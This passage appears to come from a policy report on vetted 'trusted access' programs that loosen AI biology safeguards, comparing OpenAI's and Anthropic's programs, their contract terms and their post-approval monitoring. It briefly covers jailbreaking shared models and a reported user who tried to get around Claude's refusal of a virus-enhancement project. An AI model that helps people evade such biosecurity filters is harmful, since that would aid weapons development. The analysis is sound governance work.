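His reply is convincing for a single conversation but less so for a long record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmful project produces 20 requests, each 1.2 times as likely to come from a malicious user as from a legitimate one. No single request would justify any action. If the requests were independent pieces of evidence, their combined content ratio would be 1.2 to the twentieth power, or about 38, which is stronger evidence than the twelvefold effect of vetting in the earlier example. Real requests are not independent, and a person who copies the pattern of an ordinary project can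 keep the ratio close to 1. Still, a thousand requests may give a filter evidence of intent even though one request does not.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives a different reason to distrust content checks. The paper covers biological design tools, which can produce proteins that do not exist in nature. Software can compare a new protein with known pathogens, but the protein may resemble none of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein will be toxic. The paper therefore proposes that the provider decide whether it trusts the user.

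This argument has different consequences from the argument from overlap, though the two are easy to confuse. The content check fails here because nobody knows what the protein does, a problem that better prediction would solve. In the overlap argument, the check fails because an immunologist and a poisoner can ask the same question, and better prediction would not show why either of them asked it. Vetting also helps less with an unknown protein, because even an honest researcher can produce a dangerous design without realising it.

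Feldman and colleagues still include content checks. Their second tier of protection screens the tool's output and compares it with the user's declared purpose. A researcher developing an influenza vaccine will generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system would flag them, and a reviewer would see that they fit the project and let the work continue. If a user who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the mismatch would lead to a closer review.

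A declared purpose can make the content informative again. In the formula, the viral sequences have a ratio near 1 across all users, but the ratio could be well above 1 among people who say they study mitochondria, because honest members of that group rarely need such sequences. This may be the best reason to ask about purpose. An applicant can lie on the form, but must then stay within the stated purpose to avoid attracting attention. How much that restricts them depends on how narrowly the developer defines the approved scope, since "infectious disease research" would cover almost anything.

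### Standing and intent

Reviewers can most easily check an applicant's identity, employer and record. In 2025, Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers, examining the legitimacy of their organisations, their compliance with its policies and their information security. These checks are sensible, but they don't reveal what a particular employee wants to do.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, advocates managed access so that "only responsible researchers" can use the most powerful biological AI tools. Applicants cannot document responsibility, so NTI needs a proxy for it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI by Carter and Butchello (2026), proposes requirements that rise with the risk of the tool. Low-risk tools are open to anyone, or to any user who is identifiable and legitimate. For riskier tools, users also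 need a reason to use the tool, and for full access to the riskiest they need a specific project that depends on it. A specific project comes closer to showing intent than a job title does, especially if a funder or colleague can confirm it. Even so, Carter and Butchello acknowledge that these decisions ultimately depend on the good-faith judgement of whoever makes them.

Checking a user's standing still keeps out most novices, but it does little against insiders. As Feldman and colleagues, who support user checks, acknowledge, "No access control system fully solves the insider threat problem." They also accept that a determined state could set up a front institution, and they see their proposal's main strength as deterring people who act alone.

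The insider problem is probably worse inside the overlap than in general. The formula's ratios can be multiplied only if the approval ratio describes the people who send the request in question. Someone who can ask a question that looks exactly like a virologist's is more likely than most people to be one. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial seem to have struggled partly because they did not know what to ask next. If malicious users inside the overlap are mostly trained, reviewers will approve many of them, and the true effect of vetting may be closer to the factor of 1.8 than to the factor of 12. The disguised professional questions that content filters are worst at catching tend to come from people whom an identity check is also least able to exclude.

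Vetting still has some use. A capable model can help a novice phrase a professional question, and vetting would exclude that novice. But excluding beginners is comparatively easy, so a developer cannot take it as evidence that its programme would exclude a hostile expert. The record of insiders in biology, examined in a later section, matters for the same reason.

The ratio is also very hard to measure. If applicants resembled the invented population, a programme with 5,000 of them would receive 0.05 malicious applications on average. Its staff could work for years without meeting one, so a clean record would not show whether the vetting worked. Feldman and colleagues model their proposal on the rules that require banks to verify customers and watch for suspicious transactions. Payment systems handle enormous volumes under those rules, which is good evidence that such checks are practical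 on a large scale. But banks encounter enough financial crime to learn which warning signs predict it, while developers of biology models have almost no comparable cases to learn from.

### Deterrence, tracing and revocation

The formula treats vetting as a single decision about whether to grant access, and supporters of identity checks think this leaves out much of the checks' value. Feldman and colleagues want research institutions to vouch for their staff and to lose access themselves if they repeatedly vouch for people who cause problems. Users would know that the provider could trace their activity to them. Providers would share lists of people and institutions whose access they had withdrawn, so that someone removed from one service could not simply switch to another. Carter and Butchello describe managed access as a basis for overseeing how people use a tool, as well as a way to choose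 who may use it.

Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security applies similar reasoning to biological data that could give AI models dangerous abilities. She told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to it but that scientists should not post it anonymously. As Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains, she was more concerned about specialised biological models than ordinary chatbots, but the point about anonymity applies to both.

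Deterrence works by reducing the number of malicious people who apply. If half of the five insiders in the example stayed away because their names would be on record, the expected number of malicious users with access would fall from 3.25 to 1.75, and the odds would be about 3.4 times lower than with no vetting, instead of 1.8 times. The assumption that half would stay away is invented, like the other numbers. Deterrence also depends on fear of being identified, which may well affect an employee with a career to lose but is much less of a concern for a state protecting its own agent.

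Tracing and revocation work only after access has begun, so their value depends on how quickly a person can get what they need. If a serious attempt takes weeks or months, as Anthropic and OpenAI expect, a developer that notices a problem in the third week can withhold most of the help. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan for using AI against biological threats, therefore pairs wider access with monitoring and the power to narrow or revoke that access. If an expert lacks only one answer, revocation would usually come too late. Tracing might still help investigators afterwards, as long as the account belonged to the person who used it.

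These benefits require much less than full vetting. A developer can trace a user by knowing who they are, wherever they work. Wybitul suggests that developers could use existing identity services for moderate-risk material, at a one-time cost of under $2 per user, mainly to keep an audit trail and deter misuse. Only the high-risk categories would require a professional certificate. Under this scheme, a scientist with a passport but no institution could be fully traceable and use a good deal of dual-use biology. Many of the 400,000 legitimate users in the example might be able to prove their identity but not their professional standing. A developer that requires both excludes these people and gains little extra deterrence.

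### Requests to refuse from everyone

Some requests may be worth refusing whoever sends them. For example, a malicious user might be 1,000 times as likely as a legitimate one to send a particular request. If all 10 malicious users in the example sent it, about 1,000 legitimate users would too, and the odds of malice would be about 1 to 100. Refusing it would affect only those 1,000 legitimate users instead of nearly a million. After vetting, the odds would fall to about 1 to 1,200, or about 1 to 185 if half of the malicious users were insiders. By the formula, answering approved users would then be worthwhile only if the harm from helping a malicious user were less than 1,200 times the benefit of helping a legitimate one, or 185 times in the insider case. Direct help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people would almost certainly not meet that condition.

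A universal refusal also has an advantage over vetting, because it applies to insiders and stolen accounts as much as to strangers. OpenAI applies one even to its trusted partners, whose approved uses exclude designing, planning or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties. OpenAI takes its definition of this research from a US executive order. Scientists have done some research of this type for public-health reasons, so an honest person might ask for help with it, but OpenAI has judged the work too dangerous to assist even when the person asking is who they claim to be.

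The argument from overlap therefore supports checking the user only to the extent that the overlap is large and a single mistake would do limited harm. If the overlap is small, a narrow filter for everyone can provide most of the protection, and vetting would mainly inconvenience honest scientists. If the overlap is large and the possible harm moderate, vetting is better, even with a weak approval ratio, because a filter would have to block either a great deal of useful research or nothing. If an approved insider could use an answer meant for research to cause a catastrophe, neither safeguard is satisfactory, and a developer may reasonably refuse everyone and accept the loss to research.

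### Who favours which approach

Hardly anyone who supports checking users wants to stop checking content. Wybitul's system has to classify an answer before it can decide whether the user needs a credential, and Feldman and colleagues, who are the most critical of content restrictions, still screen outputs. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), which the research organisation RAND lists among its publications, includes classifiers for the inputs and outputs of biological design tools among its priority measures, as part of a layered defence. The disagreement is over how much biological help should depend on the user's identity and who should decide.

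Anthropic wants trusted access to close the gap between what Fable will answer and what professional biologists need. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* makes a more ambitious case, arguing that advanced AI should give an advantage to the people who prevent and respond to biological threats. OpenAI's partners include the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works to speed up vaccine development. Vetting may select people who can do more good with the model than an average user can, a benefit that the odds leave out and that would justify tolerating somewhat more risk. This argument also serves OpenAI's interests, since it sells the model, and whether it is right depends on what those partners achieve.

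In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio argues that verification should be the default for advanced capabilities, with unverified users getting access only when someone has deliberately decided that they should. It wants a national standard because individual companies now make these decisions largely on their own. It leaves open whether some capabilities need firm limits for everyone.

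Most doubts about vetting users come from people who accept its goal. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions. CEPI reports that participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi wanted decisions about who counts as trusted to depend on local context, under representative and transparent governance. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, praises NTI's framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it, because promotion committees reward researchers for releasing their models openly. If many developers release comparable models without restrictions, the people a vetting programme refuses can use those models instead, and the odds of misuse among its approved users will be a poor measure of the risk to the public.

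## Which programs give vetted scientists wider access?

Anthropic and OpenAI both started by making exceptions to their existing filters. In May 2025, Anthropic gave classifier exemptions to some customers, who used the same Claude Opus 4 as everyone else.

OpenAI turned a similar exception into a program. *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an OpenAI help page from mid-2025, around the time the company released ChatGPT agent in July with the filters described earlier, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. Approved institutions could get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still blocked anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks. Approval seems to have given researchers access to some content in the filter's "high risk dual use" category, while "weaponization" content stayed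 blocked for everyone.

The program was for select institutions that already had a service agreement with OpenAI. They had to ask their account representative for an application.

### OpenAI's specialised model and its general ones

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life-sciences research, but did not release it to the public. OpenAI's application page, *Request access*, describes it as the company's most capable model for this kind of work and offers it only to eligible institutions, as a research preview. Applicants must show a clear public benefit and sound governance and security. OpenAI calls this a limited release and says applicants it can't accept now may be eligible later.

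A month later, OpenAI started Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access to the model and gives launch support to developers of defences against biological threats. One of the first was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening software for companies that make DNA to order. The software examines what a sequence would do, so that it can also catch new dangerous designs. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to connect GPT-Rosalind to a protein-engineering platform and use it to screen mutant enzymes faster. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was studying whether AI tools could help its scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures.

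Many of the kinds of work on OpenAI's list of what it most wants to support, such as literature synthesis, data harmonisation and scientific communication, would rarely trigger a content filter. Permission matters much more for help with designing laboratory protocols, which is also on the list. For some participants, the main benefits are probably the free access and technical support.

OpenAI also lets organisations apply for wider use of its ordinary, or "mainline", models through a form titled *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The form directs those who need the most biologically capable models to GPT-Rosalind. It gives no launch date, but this version must date from April 2026 or later because it mentions GPT-Rosalind. It does not mention the 2025 program, so it is unclear whether this program replaced that one.

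The permitted uses are much broader than biodefence. They cover vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, public-health work, regulatory paperwork, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means the research done before investing in a biotechnology company. Each customer may use the program only for the activities in its approved application. OpenAI does not specify which refusals it lifts, so a virologist cannot tell from the form whether approval would lift the ones that affect her work.

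### Anthropic's move from exemptions to Mythos

Anthropic first showed its Mythos class of models to only a handful of organisations because it believed no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it released a public version less than three months later. That version, Fable 5, had the broad biology filter. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the companion model, Mythos 5, as without those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and available only to a small group of partners.

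Meanwhile, exemptions of the 2025 type continued. In July 2026 Anthropic invited applications for rare-disease research grants, which recipients could spend on Opus or other generally available models it had approved for biology. It said projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

By August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a separate program that would give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. *Expanding our support for scientists* mentioned this program at the end, but was mainly about price. It announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for academic and nonprofit laboratories, and up to $50,000 in credits for individual projects. The head of a laboratory had to complete a verification form to get the seats, but passing this check only made access cheaper. Fable would still block a verified virology professor's research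 questions, even if she got Claude free for her whole laboratory.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted scientists wider access to Mythos 5.1. Participants use the model with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all its other safeguards stay in place, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026). The program was then an invitation-only beta for advanced researchers, according to documentation quoted in IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

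Accounts differ on how much the program unlocks. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI advice to life-sciences companies, quotes a Microsoft post that says Mythos 5.1 has "full cyber and bio capabilities". It also quotes Anthropic's developer guide, which says Mythos 5.1 still runs classifiers covering the same categories as Fable 5's. Both can be true if Microsoft was describing the model's abilities and Anthropic was describing which requests it will fulfill. Either way, approved scientists can still expect some refusals.

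In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and invited life scientists to apply for access. The product page for the general version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, directs teams to the program if the safeguards interfere with their legitimate work. Some teams may need it less than before. Help Net Security reported that biology blocks in early testing were about 40% less frequent with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, though the filter still stopped most research tasks.

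Security specialists can apply for wider access to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as to Mythos, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* names no cheaper model that life scientists can use with looser safeguards.

| Program | Date | Models | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier exemptions | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 at first | Some requests that the classifiers would stop | Requests that the exemption does not cover |
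| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | 2025 | OpenAI's general models | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Weaponization and other acute risks |
| GPT-Rosalind research preview | April 2026 | GPT-Rosalind | A specialised model that the public cannot use | No list on the application page |
| Rosalind Biodefense | May 2026 | GPT-Rosalind | Sponsored access and launch support for defensive projects | No list in the announcement |
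| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | 2026, exact date not given | OpenAI's mainline models | Biology research described in the approved application | Terms exclude all other uses; no list of blocked topics |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | First participants by August 2026; open to applications by November | Mythos 5.1, then Mythos 5.2 | Professional life-sciences research and development | All safeguards outside the life sciences, and some biology requests |

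The last column is the least informative because both companies describe the permitted work in far more detail than the forbidden work. They have a reason for this, since a precise list of blocked topics could help someone get around the filter. But as a result, a scientist may complete the application and then find that the one task she needed is still blocked.

### A looser filter or a separate model

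Trusted Access for Biology Research gives approved scientists the same model as the public but applies a looser filter to their accounts. A question about growing a virus might be answered in full for an approved account and refused for any other. GPT-Rosalind is a separate model reserved for approved scientists, so an ordinary account cannot send it questions at all.

Giving approved scientists a separate model with the strongest biology capability matters most when a filter fails. Anyone who jailbreaks a model shared by scientists and the public may reach all of its biology capability. With separate models, a jailbreak of the public one gives access only to what that model can do, and an outsider would have to get hold of an approved account or steal the stronger model to use it.

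Keeping GPT-Rosalind separate adds less protection the closer OpenAI's general models come to matching it, and very little if they catch up. The leading general models are capable enough in biology to need their own filters, however secure GPT-Rosalind is. OpenAI doesn't compare the models' abilities on its application pages for the two programs.

A separate model for specialists also gives the developer more control over training. SecureBio recommends leaving the most hazardous material out of training data, which would be easier to do for a public model if specialists had another one to use. The public model would still learn a great deal of biology from ordinary textbooks and papers, and could perhaps work out some of what was missing.

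A general model with a looser filter is often more convenient for scientists than a specialised biology model. Research involves programming, statistics and writing as well as biology, and a model that is good at all of them can help with a whole task. Scientists also benefit whenever the developer improves its main product. If a specialised model doesn't keep up with those improvements, its users will have to choose between a model that is better at biology and one that is better at the rest of their work.

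Anthropic's Mythos is the same model as Fable, its public version, with a looser filter, although the separate name makes it look like a reserved model. Version 5.2 costs the same under either name, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so paying more cannot replace approval for Mythos. Fable has all of Mythos's biology capability, so its filter has to cover all of it, which probably helps explain why Anthropic made that filter so broad.

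The shared design can also switch a scientist to another model partway through a study, though vetting can make this less frequent. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, so a scientist who asks Fable the same question about hundreds of samples might get some answers from Fable and others from Opus. IntuitionLabs advises research teams to record which model produced each answer. Mythos should cause fewer interruptions of this kind, but it has its own classifiers, so its users would be wise to keep the same records.

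### The part governments have played

Anthropic developed its life-sciences program and enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. The September announcement is vague about the government's role. Officials might propose participants, check them against government records or only approve Anthropic's choices. Help from a security service would strengthen the vetting, because it may know things about an applicant that no company could find out, but approval alone would add nothing to Anthropic's own checks.

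The US government had already restricted who could use Mythos. At some point between the June launch and September, export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable. Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved. In September Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on opening Mythos 5.1 to more partners in the US and abroad. An applicant who met Anthropic's requirements could therefore still have to wait for government approval.

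Governments have worked with OpenAI mainly as users and testers. In May 2026 OpenAI extended access to GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied bodies with approved missions in public health or biodefence. They can use it for early-warning systems, outbreak planning and developing countermeasures. OpenAI also works on biosecurity with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its announcement does not mention any government role in approving private applicants, and the company opened Rosalind Biodefense to qualified organisations worldwide.

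Both companies have an interest in their government partnerships, because government partners can make a program look more trustworthy and are also potential customers. A partnership is therefore not by itself evidence that a program selects the right people, though the companies' interest doesn't make government involvement improper.

### Participants and results

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives participation figures in its program announcements and application pages. Anthropic refers to its "first participants" and to "a set of US organizations", and the second phrase covers cybersecurity as well as biology. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, an earlier invitation-only program for Mythos models, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, but that figure does not show how many of them, if any, were doing biology. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI names a few partners but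 gives no total.

The number of rejected applications would be at least as useful. The case for vetting depends partly on the share of honest applicants who are approved, which the earlier example assumed was 60%. If the real programs approve 95% of them, vetting hinders little legitimate research, but if they approve only 10%, most researchers who want wider access are no better off than under the filter alone. An approval rate would still leave out scientists who didn't apply because they expected to be rejected.

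The evidence of benefit comes from the companies' own tests of their models. In the most impressive test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source software and asked it to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Designing a binder is the first step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations then made and tested the designs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical in the field. On three targets, the binders attached ten times more strongly than the best designs entered in competitions run by the company Adaptyv Bio.

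Outside laboratories did the measuring, which makes this stronger evidence than a written benchmark. Anthropic qualifies the tenfold figure in a footnote. For one of the three targets, a Nipah virus protein, the comparison includes only designs aimed at one region of the protein. A competition entry aimed at a different region was about as strong as Mythos's best design.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5.1 rewrite parts of seven open-source biology models, which then ran up to 2.5 times faster with identical results. Anthropic estimated that the changes would cut computing costs by 30–60% for analyses that run such models thousands of times. Academic laboratories, which often can't afford the engineers who normally do this work, could benefit without joining any program because Anthropic planned to publish the faster versions.

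Neither test shows how much a scientist gains from being approved, because that depends on what she could have used otherwise. A later comparison suggests that the difference may sometimes be small. Anthropic reports that in a 24-hour test of binder design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off scored 82.6%. Mythos 5.1, the model the first approved scientists used, scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5 is available to everyone with safeguards on, so judging by this test, Anthropic could have given vetted biologists most of the benefit by loosening that model's filter for them.

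One test is a weak basis for a general conclusion, and the page gives no margin of error for the scores. The page also omits the score scientists need for a fair comparison, Fable 5.2's with its filter on and Opus 5 answering the blocked questions. Anthropic does publish this kind of comparison for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The filter therefore made little difference to the total, but the test covers much more than biology, and the loss may be concentrated in the few tasks relevant to a virologist.

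OpenAI's partners had no results to report when Rosalind Biodefense began. Fourth Eon was looking forward to testing the model, and Livermore's director of bioresilience wrote that the work "may help" preparedness. CEPI's 100 Days Mission for faster vaccines could eventually provide a more concrete measure of the program's benefit. But if a vaccine arrived sooner, it would be hard to separate GPT-Rosalind's contribution from that of the manufacturers, regulators and trial staff.

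## How are applicants checked, and what is monitored after approval?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they give wider biology access to vetted organisations. The developer checks the organisation, which then takes much of the responsibility for the people who use the model. For example, a hypothetical university virology group of one professor, two postdoctoral researchers and four doctoral students is developing a vaccine from a weakened virus. Public models keep blocking the group's questions about cultures that fail to grow, so the professor decides to apply for trusted access.

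### Identity, authority and purpose

She tries OpenAI first. If she applies for GPT-Rosalind, the company's restricted life-sciences model, OpenAI collects basic information about the university and checks her government identity document after she submits the form. For wider use of its general models, OpenAI asks for an identity it can verify but doesn't specify a document. It doesn't describe any identity check for the postdocs or students in either program, so it relies on the university to know who they are.

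The professor must also show that she belongs to the university and has authority to apply on its behalf, and she declares that she has all the internal approvals she needs. Professors usually can't sign contracts for their universities, so the research contracts office would probably have to take part. Its involvement is also useful because someone outside the group then knows what the group has asked for.

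The research purpose must be consistent with the institution's mission. This condition rules out much of biology for a company that makes diagnostic tests, but it hardly limits a university's virology group, because a university's mission covers almost any legitimate research. For GPT-Rosalind, the work must also have a clear public benefit, which a vaccine project can easily show.

The description of the project matters more than its fit with the mission, because it becomes the approved scope. "Laboratory research support" is among the activities that OpenAI may approve, and almost any question from the group would fit under it. If the professor instead writes that the group is weakening one named virus for a vaccine, a question about an unrelated pathogen will stand out. But if an unexpected result then made the group want to compare its strain with a related virus, it would have to tell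 OpenAI and probably wait for a new approval. Applicants therefore have a reason to describe their work broadly, while reviewers need detail for the scope to be useful in monitoring. OpenAI's terms don't specify how detailed the description must be.

The professor declares that the form is accurate to the best of her knowledge after reasonable checks, but the university guarantees that it is correct "in all respects". It is a material breach of the contract to give false or misleading information, or to fail to tell OpenAI in writing when something on the form changes.

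### Controls inside the institution

OpenAI also has applicants for the general models confirm that they have certain controls and will keep them for as long as they use the program:

- policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as anonymous reporting or a whistleblower procedure
- basic controls on insider risk, such as regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people in privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate
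- a named person who is responsible for detecting and responding to insider threats and who actively oversees use of the program

In the virology group, an access review might mean comparing the list of account holders with the list of people still working on the vaccine. Separation of duties might mean that the person who creates accounts is not the only one who checks how the group uses them.

The named person is harder to choose. The professor understands her group's questions better than a security officer would, and she might notice one unrelated to the vaccine. But if she holds the post, nobody oversees her. OpenAI's terms do not require the named person to be independent of the research team. A sensible university would probably appoint its biosafety officer, who knows some biology and does not work for the professor.

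OpenAI sets conditions for GPT-Rosalind that are not in the terms for its general models. The institution must give access only to people with a defined and approved need, give each person no more access than the job requires (the principle of least privilege), and withdraw access promptly when the need ends. It must also protect its systems against account compromise. A student who only analyses sequencing data should therefore not get GPT-Rosalind just because the rest of the group has it, and a postdoc's account should close when she leaves.

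OpenAI can ask for documents before approval and at any time afterwards, but much of the initial evidence is the university's own signed statements. A policy document doesn't show whether staff follow the policy. Interviews, a visit or a record of past cases could, but OpenAI's application pages mention none of these.

| Criterion | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Government identity document | The applicant exists and has given her real name | What she wants to do, or who else will use the model |
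| Affiliation and authority | The institution exists and supports the application | Whether every member of the group shares the institution's aims |
| Research purpose | The project makes scientific sense and fits the institution | Whether anyone has a second, undeclared purpose |
| Biosafety and security measures | The institution is competent to do the work and protect its systems | How its staff will use what they learn |
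| Misconduct channels, insider-risk controls and a named lead | Someone has the job of noticing a problem | Whether that person will notice it or report it, and what any user intends |
| Record of compliance | Nobody detected a serious breach in the past | What users got away with, or will do with fewer filters |

None of these criteria reveals intent, and more documents would not necessarily help. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifiers flagged the request, and the user tried to get around the refusal. Application forms collect evidence such as a real institutional affiliation and a formal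 research proposal, but in this case the content of the project and the user's later behaviour were more informative than the affiliation.

Even a full investigation may not establish whether a user intends harm. Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological research but did not name the scientists or institutions, because exposure could harm legitimate work. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng* adds that Anthropic could not establish harmful intent with certainty in every case, even though it had the users' requests, which reveal much more than an application form alone.

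### What the contract adds

If OpenAI approves the group, an addendum on biology research becomes part of the university's main agreement with the company. OpenAI's terms require the university to give notice within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse or compromise of its access, and any other violation. This covers a student who lends her login to a colleague, or a postdoc who uses the account for paid consulting. Read literally, the 24 hours begin when the incident happens, even if the university discovers it later, so a university that learned of a stolen password after a week would already be late. OpenAI may well apply the clause less strictly.

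Under its terms, OpenAI can take any action it considers necessary for security "in its sole discretion". It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand further documents or assurances, impose new limits, or go to court. The terms don't provide for an appeal or a warning before a suspension. Suspending access without warning makes sense if a malicious user may control the account, because a warning would give them time to finish what they were doing. But an innocent group could lose access to the model halfway through a series of experiments because someone misread a legitimate question.

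The university also indemnifies OpenAI, which means it covers reasonable legal fees and whatever OpenAI has to pay third parties if someone uses the approved credentials in violation of the terms. This clause overrides anything to the contrary in the main agreement. Since it covers "any use" of the credentials that breaks the terms, it seems to include use by a thief. OpenAI exempts government bodies that are legally barred from accepting such a clause. Some public universities may qualify, but a private one would have to accept a potentially very large liability or give up the application.

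The indemnity gives the university a financial reason to monitor its accounts, but the university's incentive to report problems is more mixed. A prompt report could lead to the group losing its access and help prove that someone broke the terms, while an unrecorded suspicion may never be discovered. Concealment is itself a violation, but OpenAI can act on it only if it finds out. A promise not to penalise institutions that report quickly would reduce this problem, but the addendum doesn't include one.

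The addendum does not set a renewal date. Instead, OpenAI relies on the duty to report changes and on its right to ask for more information throughout the access period. Whether this works better than a yearly form may depend on how often OpenAI asks. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version online. Changes are not retroactive, but continued use counts as acceptance, so someone at the university has to keep checking the page.

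### Anthropic's criteria and levels of access

The professor would have faced a shorter list of requirements at Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic checked legitimacy, basic security and past compliance, and wanted an established relationship with any customer it exempted. It did not list a channel for reporting misconduct, an insider-risk lead or a deadline for reporting incidents, though it may have asked about these privately or put them in individual contracts.

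A developer can look at how an existing customer has behaved, which it can't learn from an application form. If a university had used Claude for two years, Anthropic could check how many accounts it had, what they were normally used for and whether any had caused trouble. A university that had never been a customer would have no such history, even if its laboratory were excellent.

The group's clean record is limited evidence of how its members would behave with an exemption, because they built it while the filters were on and most dangerous questions would have been refused. The record shows that nobody in the group repeatedly tried to get past the filters, but someone might behave differently without them.

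Anthropic puts applications for its research credits through a biosecurity assessment of the project itself, which is meant to catch proposals that could speed up harmful uses. Such an assessment would cover whether the virology group's experiments are safe to support even if everyone in the group is honest. For dual-use biology, this may be more useful than checking whether the university is legitimate.

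The current route for life scientists is Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 gives no criteria, levels of approval or renewal dates for them. The company has explained its program for security specialists in far more detail. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams can apply for one of three tiers, depending on their work.

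Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access, the lowest tier of cyber access, within a few days. Reviews for Red Team Access, which adds authorised simulated attacks, may take a few weeks, and organisations that qualify receive Defense Access while they wait. Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for the highest tier, which is for testing systems such as power grids. For GPT-Rosalind, by comparison, OpenAI promises only that a member of its team will review the form and follow up, and gives no timeframe.

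Anthropic also measured what the lower tiers unlock. It gave Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations and let it attempt each one five times. Without program access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the model could start, but the safeguards stopped 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, the safeguards stopped none, and the model completed 34. The operations went well beyond ordinary defence, so the blocks under Defense Access may be what Anthropic intended. Still, the results show that an approved user can remain almost as restricted as the public on some kinds of task. The professor could judge whether an application was worth the trouble if there were a similar test for biology, with stages of a vaccine project in place of cyber operations.

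A tiered biology program could approve a team's ordinary work separately from a single high-risk project. The virology group might receive general approval for its cultures and data analysis, then apply again for the one experiment that changes how the virus behaves. The second approval could remove more of the filters because its scope would be much narrower. That would match Carter and Butchello, who require a specific project for the riskiest tools.

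How often approval must be renewed could depend on the risk. With yearly renewal, a change made a month after approval might go unreviewed for eleven months, unless the university reported it or monitoring detected it. Renewal every six months would cut that to five months at most. Shorter intervals mean more paperwork, so they seem worthwhile mainly for projects where one new member or a change of aim would alter the risk considerably.

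Outsiders cannot yet tell how well either company applies its criteria, because neither company's program pages report refusal rates or the results of an outside audit. An auditor could confidentially examine a sample of approved and refused applications, check whether reviewers treated similar groups alike, and publish the error rate without revealing anyone's research. The audit would also test the signed promises about institutional controls, which developers must now take largely on trust.

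### Supervision after approval

Offline monitoring can be more accurate than a real-time filter but, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025, it can't intervene immediately. If one of the students asked for something dangerous at noon, the model might answer at once, and monitoring might not flag the request until that evening.

Anthropic keeps data for Mythos models for 30 days by default, which may be too short to cover a long weapons project. At the end of a ten-week project, the stored record would cover less than half of the work, unless Anthropic had kept suspicious conversations for longer. Keeping everything for a year would fix this but make the confidentiality problem, discussed below, much worse.

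The virology group routinely grows and alters a virus, so the monitor has to compare the group's questions with the approved scope. It can look for questions about other organisms, questions about methods not needed for the vaccine, or a sudden change in how an account is used.

This comparison has to be accurate to keep the number of false alarms manageable. If, for illustration, each of the group's seven members had 20 conversations a week, the group would produce 600 in 30 days. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of them would raise 12 false alarms, and 100 similar groups would produce 1,200 a month, all of which someone who knows virology would have to read. If the monitor could use the approved scope to cut that rate to 0.2%, there would be 120 a month, which a small team could manage.

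The only public figure for how many cases such a review finds comes from ordinary use of Claude. Báo Gia Lai reports that in a 30-day review, Anthropic identified about 35 separate research cases with worrying signs and blocked the accounts involved. People could examine that many cases individually. The figure does not show how many cases the review missed or how many of the 35 involved honest scientists. The number could also be different among vetted groups, because their everyday work resembles the cases Anthropic is looking for.

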